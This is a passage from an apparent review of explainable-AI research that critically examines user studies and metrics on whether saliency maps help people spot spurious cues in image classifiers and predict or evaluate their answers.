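A second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added that group. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. Participants rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced an answer. A control group saw only the model's answers.

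| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only when given a warning. The researchers take this as evidence that existing explanations work poorly for finding spurious cues, even when people know what to look for.

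SmoothGrad does slightly better in the table than that suggests. People shown SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. The warned TCAV users ended up at 2 because they had given even the normal model only a 3. The control groups, who saw only the model's answers, did not rate the spurious model lower, and the warned control group rated it higher. So the maps did make people hesitate. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who chooses it would not stop the model from being sold. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, because a few people changing their minds can move one by a whole point.

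### Cues that nobody suspects

The same paper tested the maps separately from the people. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis in knees and to recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class. Then they added the same cue to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers changed to the class with the planted cue. They counted a network as normal only if fewer than 10% of its answers changed for every cue and class.

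They compared maps with SSIM, the similarity score from the scrambling tests, on which 1 means that two pictures are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Write $E_s$ for a map from the spurious network, $E_n$ for one from the normal network, $x$ for an image without the cue, $x^+$ for the same image with it, and $m$ for an ideal map that marks only the cue. The three measures are

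$$\text{known cue}=\text{SSIM}\big(E_s(x^+),m\big),\quad \text{cause for concern}=\text{SSIM}\big(E_s(x),E_n(x)\big),\quad \text{false alarm}=\text{SSIM}\big(E_n(x^+),E_s(x^+)\big)$$

These are the results for X-rays of hands:

| | Tag: known cue | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
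| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The first column supports using maps to confirm a suspicion. If an engineer suspects that the model relies on the tag and draws maps for X-rays that have one, the maps mark the tag fairly well.

The cause-for-concern measure represents an engineer who has no such suspicion and happens to look at X-rays without tags. If the spurious network's maps look just like a normal network's, nothing will alert the engineer, so a high value is bad. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. But three of the four values are only weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. The difference may have little to do with the tag, because noise lowers SSIM, as Binder and colleagues pointed out, and two separately trained networks can have different maps anyway.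 The engineer also has no normal network to compare against.

The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that a map can only mark what is in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a classifier that mistook a sheep for a cow. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, because the classifier had learned to depend on a red patch that this photograph lacked. The researchers found the patch by looking for the training images that had most influenced the mistake, which were of sheep with the patch. This result is more encouraging for influential training images than the ratings of 3 in the user study, but it comes from a single illustrated case.

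The false-alarm column shows that even when a network ignored the tag, its maps for tagged X-rays were moderately similar to those of the network that depended on it. A tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, and some map methods respond to edges regardless of what the network has learned. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) found that explanations of biased models tended to suggest bias, but so did explanations of relatively unbiased ones. Someone who rejects every model whose map marks the tag would therefore reject some good models.

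Blur is a harder cue because it is not an object in one place. Suppose that a classifier recognises a blurred background by comparing two neighbouring pixels in it:

$$\text{score}=1-(x_1-x_2)^2$$

When the background is completely smooth, $x_1=x_2$ and the score is 1. The gradient with respect to $x_1$, $-2(x_1-x_2)$, is then 0, so a gradient map stays dark. Integrated gradients start from a black image, which is also perfectly smooth and scores 1, so there is no difference in score to divide among the pixels. Covering both pixels with a grey square also leaves the score at 1. All three methods therefore assign no importance to the background, although it is the only thing the classifier uses. Real blur is not perfectly smooth, so it leaves some trace in the maps. But even a map that marked the whole background would not show that blurring was the reason, and many viewers would look for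 an object there instead.

The blur measurements deserve some caution because the paper's appendix also lists scores from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. Those scores would mean that the maps marked the blurred area quite well.

Models can rely on cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same team in which classifiers of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease relied on invisible signs of the patient's sex and race. The team found this by numerically comparing two sets of maps, one for the disease and one for the patient's sex or race. A doctor could not have recognised these signs by looking at the disease maps alone.

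### Is the information missing, or do people miss it?

When people fail to catch a bad model, the map may lack the necessary information, or people may be unable to find it there. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) simulate participants to distinguish these two causes in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a program, called an agent, on the same information that people in a study would see, then test it on new cases. If the agent succeeds where people fail, the information is there and people are missing it.

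They applied this to one of the defects from the quality-testing study, wrong labels in the training data. An agent that saw photographs with the model's answers detected the defect more than 95% of the time. An agent that saw photographs with gradient or integrated gradients maps was right only 50% to 65% of the time, not much better than guessing. The testers who ignored the maps and checked the breed names were apparently doing the sensible thing. (Strictly, a failed agent shows only that this agent could not find the information, and a better one might.)

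Chen and colleagues could not repeat the test for planted backgrounds because the original code was not available, but there is other evidence that the maps contained useful information about that defect. In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and it could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. They compared its maps with an ideal map that marked only the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although both did well against a less strict standard. A viewer who knew what to look for should have been able to see the problem in most of these maps.

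People can miss information that an explanation contains, at least when it is a table of numbers. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, participants used LIME weights to work out whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. After 16 practice cases, the agent was right 94.5% of the time. Twenty people who had practised on 15 cases averaged 69.4%, well below the agent but above the 48.6% for people without explanations.

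Another task shows that one explanation sometimes contains too little information for anyone to answer reliably. The agent had to detect that someone had replaced missing ages in a dataset with the average age. It used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It was right 63.2% of the time with one explanation, 84% with ten, and 99.8% with a hundred.

### Where maps have exposed a bad cue

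Despite these disappointing results, maps did reveal a bad cue in several cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a map to find the copyright tag on the horse pictures. According to *RoentMod* (2025), heat maps have also exposed visible shortcuts in medical classifiers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) used maps of individual concepts to find a spurious cue, then searched for other classes affected by the same artefact.

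In all of these cases, the maps' readers were researchers who could follow up a suspicion, not participants who had to decide after seeing a few pictures. Successes are also more likely than failures to be published, because researchers can't report a cue they overlooked.

Lay observers have also succeeded with text. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was right on 94.0% of its test messages but only 57.3% of pages from real religious websites, because it relied on things such as authors' names. The other was right on 88.6% of its test messages and 69.0% of the website pages. Most workers who saw the important words for both classifiers side by side picked the one that did better on the websites, despite its lower test accuracy. This was easier than the dog task because the workers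 had a second model for comparison, and because an author's name is obviously irrelevant to a message's topic, while a bright patch beside a dog could mean several things.

The number of maps a person looks at matters as well. One practitioner interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) complained that a few bad examples could be "a real pattern or merely subtle noise". Good examples are no safer. If a share $r$ of the photographs contain the cue, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen maps is

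$$P=1-(1-r)^n$$

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag, so 20 maps would have a 99% chance of including at least one tagged picture. If only 2% of pictures had the tag, the chance would be 33%, and an engineer would need about 150 maps to raise it to 95%. *RoentMod* mentions the expert time this takes as a drawback of heat maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reduces the work by dividing each photograph into meaningful regions, such as "snow" or "dog", and adding up how much credit each kind of region gets over many maps. Its tables revealed cues present in only a small fraction of images, but they can only reveal cues that the segmentation program separates from the rest of the picture. When Adebayo and colleagues segmented their tagged images automatically, the program isolated the tag in just 25% of them, and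 it was no use for stripes or blur.

Someone who suspects a particular cue can test it without a map. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the tag to X-rays and counting how many predictions changed. The test also helps identify false alarms, because if a network doesn't use the tag, adding it won't change the predictions, however brightly the map highlights it.

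## Do saliency maps help people judge or predict the model's answers?

Looking for spurious cues is mostly a job for developers. Users more often have to decide whether to believe a classifier's answer, or predict how it will classify the next photograph. A faithful map could help with both. For example, someone who knows that the toy classifier relies mostly on grass will doubt an answer of "dog" for an empty lawn.

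### Predicting the next answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training data, along with the network's answers. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph in question, because it could have revealed the answer. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50p.

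Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct answer per 14 photographs. Showing a bar chart of the network's scores for ten classes had no significant effect.

The result looks worse when compared with answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71.4%. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, with six correct detections and four false ones, and missed it in the other four. Participants didn't know this proportion, but they had a hint, because the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples.

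Participants mainly had trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features listed with maps were things that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the answer but have no particular place in the picture. People who know that legs matter still can't tell from that how far the score will fall when the legs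 are hidden. And when the network had missed an animal, the map was usually almost empty, so it gave no clue why.

These maps came from a version of LRP, which the researchers chose over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its outlines. Sixt and colleagues had found that some versions of LRP produce nearly the same map for every class, so a more faithful method might have helped more.

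### Expecting the model to agree

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that people overestimate a network because they project their own beliefs onto it. If they can see that a picture shows a barn, they assume the network will label it a barn too.

In this study, 631 participants guessed which of two labels the network ResNet-50 had given to each photograph. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. For example, it labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". Some participants saw saliency maps, drawn with a method mathematically equivalent to RISE. Some saw example photographs of both classes, and some saw maps and examples together. The table compares two of these groups with an imaginary person who always knows the right label and assumes that the network does too.

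| Correct predictions | Network right | Network wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary person | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Maps and well-chosen examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

People without explanations behaved much like the imaginary person. Seeing maps and examples together made people better at predicting the network's errors and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. When Yang and colleagues separated the two kinds of explanation, the maps had this same effect, but well-chosen examples helped people predict correct answers and did little to help them predict errors.

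Yang and colleagues suggest that maps expose errors by showing the network attending to senseless or ambiguous features, such as thin metal strips that could belong to an electric fan or a buckle. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that maps made people more doubtful overall. In their statistical model, adding maps reduced the odds that a participant expected the correct label by about 35% when the network was wrong and by about 43% when it was right. If the maps had helped people pick out the mistakes, the drop should have been larger when the network was wrong.

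General doubt pays off in a test where the network is usually wrong. If the network is right on a share $p$ of the photographs, and an explanation changes people's accuracy by $\Delta_R$ when it is right and by $\Delta_W$ when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_R + (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

For maps and examples together, $\Delta_R$ was −6.4 points and $\Delta_W$ was 11.4 points, a gain of about 5 points with $p$ at one third. If the same changes held for a network that is right 80% of the time, people would lose about 3 points. They would break even if the network were right about 64% of the time. The changes might well differ for a more accurate network, but the calculation shows how much a result can depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test.

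### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Predicting a model's answer is good practice for a developer, but a user normally sees the answer and has to decide whether it is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw photographs labelled by the network ResNet-34, along with its confidence in each label, and accepted or rejected the labels. One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers usually test such networks, and the other used photographs of 120 dog breeds.

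A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Some participants saw only the label and the confidence score. Others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score;
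- a salient-object map, which marks whatever object stands out in the photograph;
- three training photographs of the predicted class that the network treats as most similar to the one in question.

| Correct decisions | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| With Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| With extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| With salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
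| With similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM heat maps with the confidence score did barely better than people shown the score alone, and people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. One test picture, a bee-eater that the network labelled "lorikeet", suggests why. Photographs of real lorikeets show visibly different colours, but the heat map only marks the bee-eater, as it would have if the label had been right.

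None of the explanations helped people with the dog images, and people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Someone who can't distinguish the breeds can't learn from a patch over a dog's body which feature to check, and photographs of a nearly identical breed can seem to confirm the wrong label.

The maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each type occurs in practice. They compared the participants with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people shown confidence scores 84.8%, and people shown heat maps up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people shown confidence scores alone or any of the heat maps did worse. Only people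 shown similar photographs beat the rule, at 82.9%. The researchers point out that about half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, which most people know well, while few people are experts on dog breeds.

A separate test with 11 machine learning researchers gave a similar ranking. The six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who used Grad-CAM 68.0%. These groups are too small to show much about experts, but Grad-CAM evidently wasn't a strong aid even for people familiar with it.

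### A map that ignores the classifier

The row for the salient-object map is the most informative in the table. The map came from PoolNet, a program trained to find the object that stands out in a photograph. PoolNet doesn't use the classifier whose answer is in question, so its map contains no information about that classifier.

People who saw the salient-object map did about as well as people who saw Grad-CAM (72.1% against 72.6% on ImageNet, and 61.7% against 60.6% on dogs). The salient-object map was also one of the three heat maps that improved decisions on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It helped people there without any information about what the classifier had used, perhaps by picking out the object from a busy scene.

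Similar averages don't prove that the two maps are equally useful. With about 30 people per group and individual scores that varied by about 8 points, the margin of error for the difference on ImageNet is roughly 4 points either way. People shown salient-object maps also tended to reject more labels than other participants did. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, this would have raised their scores even if they understood the pictures no better.

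The control is also a harder test for some tasks than for others. People can judge whether a bird is a lorikeet without knowing what the network looked at. In an experiment reviewed by Müller, people had to predict a classifier's answers instead. They did worse with maps of whatever stood out in the picture than with no map, and did better with real saliency maps.

### Agreeing too easily

Saliency maps can also make wrong answers more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues saw this most clearly with the adversarial dog photographs, where adding any explanation tended to make people accept the network's mistakes. People who saw only the confidence score caught the most errors.

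In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) measured how readily people believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. They removed the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation, and asked 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per condition how confident they were that a prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, they would judge 52.6% of predictions correctly if half the predictions were right. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the incorrect ones.

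The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. That may be right, but the experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the maps caused the belief. The participants may have trusted the model by default, as people without explanations did in the barn and flagpole experiment.

Müller provides better evidence that maps can be the cause, citing five studies in which maps increased people's agreement with a model without making them more accurate. People tend to infer that an answer is right when the map marks an informative part of the picture. In one study, people with maps agreed more often with the model's low-confidence answers and less often with its high-confidence ones. In another, well-placed maps that were easy to interpret led people to agree whether or not the model was right. Müller also mentions the suggestion that easy-to-use explanations are more seductive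 and so lead people to copy more of the model's errors.

This seems to be the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found, since their maps made people more doubtful. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues reminded participants that "the robot" sometimes makes mistakes, and many of their pictures showed familiar things. Someone who can see that a building is a barn will notice if the map marks something else, but people who don't know bird species can't check the model's answer, so a bright patch on the bird looks like a reason to accept it. Yang and colleagues did find that maps were most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories.

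### When the answer is in the map

Over-agreement is less of a problem when people compare several answers at once. In the main task of the HIVE study, participants saw four possible answers for the same picture, each with its own map but no name, and had to pick the right one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their success depended heavily on whether the model was right.

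| Picking the right answer out of four | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct answer only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. They were better at picking the answer the model had chosen. For wrong bird predictions with Grad-CAM, they identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they picked the correct answer. The maps therefore contained some readable information about the model, but it didn't help people correct the model's mistakes.

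Without class names, a group that saw no maps could only have guessed, so Kim, Meister and colleagues compared the results with chance. Beating chance shows that the maps contain some information, but not that they would help a user who can also see the label.

BagNet's maps are faithful by design. The model calculates how much evidence each small region of the picture provides for each class, and its answer is the class with the largest total. The maps show this evidence directly, so participants could find the model's answer by picking the reddest of the four maps. On ImageNet, they picked the model's answer 46.8% of the time when the model was right and 34.0% when it was wrong. The differences between the maps decided the model's answer but were too small for people to see reliably.

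Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested maps designed to reveal the answers to two tasks. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning. In the first task, two networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' answers, then chose which network was more likely to be right about each new picture. In the second, they predicted whether a network's answer would change if a large rectangle of the picture was blurred.

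The special maps followed simple rules. In the first task, if a network had detected a bus or train, its map marked a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If it had detected nothing, the map marked some other object. When the two networks agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. Anyone who worked out these rules could always find the right answer by comparing the maps. In the blur task, the special maps showed only how the network behaved in general.

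| | Better network | Effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Special maps, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Special maps, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each group had only about six people, and the margins of error were around 10 points. The special maps raised accuracy by 8 and 11 points when participants could also see them for the questions, and gains of that size would be valuable if real, so the experiment can't show that such maps are useless. Comparing 75.6% with the 100% that the special maps made possible in the first task is more informative.

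Participants' comments suggest that they never worked out the rules. One concluded that a network "looks for long horizontal smears". Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined users who soon learn to read such giveaway highlights, but in this study 32 examples were not enough, even for people who knew about machine learning.

The special maps did help people describe the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw them noticed that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and one of the six who saw no maps. But in the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring didn't change the answer when the network had found no bus or train, a simple and useful pattern that only three of the 24 people with real maps mentioned. The counts are small, but Im and colleagues suspect that explanations led people to overlook simple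 patterns in the answers. People who saw maps with the questions mostly described reading each map separately, while those who had maps only for the examples more often compared similar pictures.

### What people would give up for an explanation

People seem to value explanations even when they gain little from them. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over the model with explanations they had just used. On average, participants wanted it to be more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 for a self-driving car.

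The question was hypothetical, and some of the people who answered it had used explanations other than heat maps. Participants may also want explanations for purposes that the tasks didn't measure, such as finding out what went wrong after an accident. Still, the same people had just struggled to separate right answers from wrong ones, and many seem to have been unaware of this until the researchers told them their scores. Participants' average rating of how well they understood the method then fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

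### Why the studies disagree

Müller's 2024 review gives the most detailed account of why some experiments find a benefit and others don't. It covers 68 studies from 52 publications, all using real networks and real maps, and counts only effects on performance. Of these studies, 47 compared seeing a map with seeing no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55.3% of the 47, worsened it in 29.8% and had no effect in 70.2%, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

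The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes, as when Yang and colleagues' experiment found both a benefit and a drawback. A study with a large overall benefit and a small loss in one condition counts equally towards both totals. So the 55.3% doesn't mean that a map is more likely than not to help, and Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from the totals.

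Müller found that whether saliency maps helped depended most on the task. Maps helped more often with questions about the model, and the most consistent evidence was for detecting that it relies on the wrong thing. They rarely helped with questions about the picture, such as what it shows. Maps were useful for questions about the model mostly when the model was wrong, and for questions about the picture only when the model was right.

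Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where a model found its evidence but not what it found there. The location is enough to reveal that a classifier depends on the snow, but it doesn't explain why a network confuses two species of fox, because the map marks the same parts of the animal for both. The location can also be enough for teaching. In two studies, maps showed learners which features separate similar classes, and the learners did better in a later test.

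This account fits most of the experiments described here. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants about the model and found a small benefit, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the picture and found little or none on their full set of images. But the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart. Müller counts accepting or rejecting a label as a question about the picture in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but as a question about the model in another. Müller also devised these categories after seeing the results, so they need testing in new experiments that change only the task.

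The results also depend on what researchers compare the maps with. People with maps usually did better than random guessing, although not in every condition. Ordinary maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. Many of those studies were designed to promote a new method, so the comparison may have been unfair to ordinary maps. People with maps usually did no better than the model alone.

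Studies can also disagree because they use different mixes of right and wrong model answers. Suppose a map raises people's agreement with the model by 10 points, whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right on 80% of the test pictures, people's accuracy rises by 6 points. If it is right on only a third, their accuracy falls by about 3 points, even though the map and their understanding of it are the same.

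Some reported effects may be due to chance. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and that figure includes studies that only said whether a difference was significant. Müller didn't exclude studies for weak methods, in order to collect as wide a range of conditions as possible.

### Later reviews

The review appeared in a journal in 2025, and newer analyses of explanations in general have reached similar conclusions. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined results from experiments with several kinds of explanation. People did better with an AI's answers and explanations than with no help, but the explanations added little beyond the answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, which is another reason to be cautious about the positive results.

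*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten told participants whether their decisions had been right. None of the 74 tested the effect of this feedback. Participants in the barn and flagpole experiment received no feedback on their guesses either. Without feedback, people can't find out that they agree with the model too often, or that a certain kind of map tends to accompany its mistakes. Some of the disappointing results may therefore be due to people having little chance to learn.

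Small samples are still a problem in new experiments. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts with concept-based explanations were right 75% of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), even with a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement. In the paper's study of lay people, giving them a more accurate model improved their accuracy the most.

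## Do the maps people like best also score best and help most?

User experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often choose a saliency method by running a faithfulness test or by asking people which maps they prefer. Either shortcut works only if the maps it ranks highest are also the ones that help people most. Several studies have checked this by ranking the same maps in more than one way.

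### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict a classifier's answers. They collected data from 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the data from the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and then repeated this twice with fresh examples.

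Six groups saw saliency maps while they studied, each from a different method. Another group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a photograph, which a program had drawn without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests. Usefulness after $K$ examples is a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying without maps})}$$

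A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the first task, people who studied with Grad-CAM were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratio of the Grad-CAM group's accuracy to the other group's averages 1.34 across the three tests.

That task used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. In the third, ResNet-50 had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the answers people saw were wrong.

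| Usefulness (no map = 1) | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no map. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it is the only one with an asterisk in two tasks. But Grad-CAM has a higher average over those two tasks (1.22 against about 1.17), and its 1.10 for leaves is almost the same as integrated gradients' 1.11, which has an asterisk. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps more than Grad-CAM.

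The researchers then compared usefulness with the deletion score, which measures how fast the classifier's score falls as a program removes the highest-ranked pixels. They found a weak, possibly inverse relationship, since some of the least useful methods for wolves and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. They concluded that faithfulness measures do not predict usefulness.

Six methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, because a correlation across six points has to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The results for foxes add little evidence, since no method helped there and the differences in usefulness may be noise.

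Colin and colleagues also tested two other explanations for why maps sometimes fail. The first was that complicated maps are harder to use. They estimated complexity from how well each map compressed as a JPEG, and found that simpler maps were more useful for wolves and huskies but not clearly so for leaves. The second was that the marked parts of the two classes look too much alike. They measured visual similarity numerically and found that maps were less useful when those parts were more alike, and the foxes had high similarity with every method. These results fit Müller's explanation, in the 2024 review, that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. However, the foxes also differ from the wolves and leaves in other ways, and three tasks are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of similarity.

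### Three methods, ranked three ways

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared liking, usefulness and mathematical measures in a single experiment. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs of one class with the matching saliency maps and estimated how often ResNet-50 classifies that class correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

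| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
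| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants liked and trusted Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation maps about equally. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion and location.

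Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three points, and some of it may come from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw the Grad-CAM maps over a clear photograph, the LIME maps over a faint one and the guided backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them, although the original photograph always appeared above the map. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can compare the methods with each other but can't show whether any of them helped.

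Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain, so its success is better evidence of a problem with the measures than of the method's quality. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. It is a poor choice for audits because it mostly ignores the class.

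Counting wins also gives seven different measures equal weight. Only three of them concern faithfulness, and guided backpropagation lost one of those, insertion, to Grad-CAM. The location measure rewards maps that mark the object, as plausible maps do. Kares and colleagues may also have read the sparseness measure backwards. They take a low value to mean a simple map, which makes Grad-CAM the simplest. But they calculated sparseness with Quantus, a software package that uses a Gini index, where a higher value means that fewer pixels hold most of the credit. If higher values count as simpler, guided backpropagation wins five of the seven measures.

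The researchers also checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps did well on a given measure. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME, and better location scores went with smaller errors for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. On several other measures, better scores went with larger errors. These results are fragile because there were 21 tests on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. A few classes whose accuracy was hard to guess for unrelated reasons could have produced a link in either direction.

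### What people reward when they rate a map

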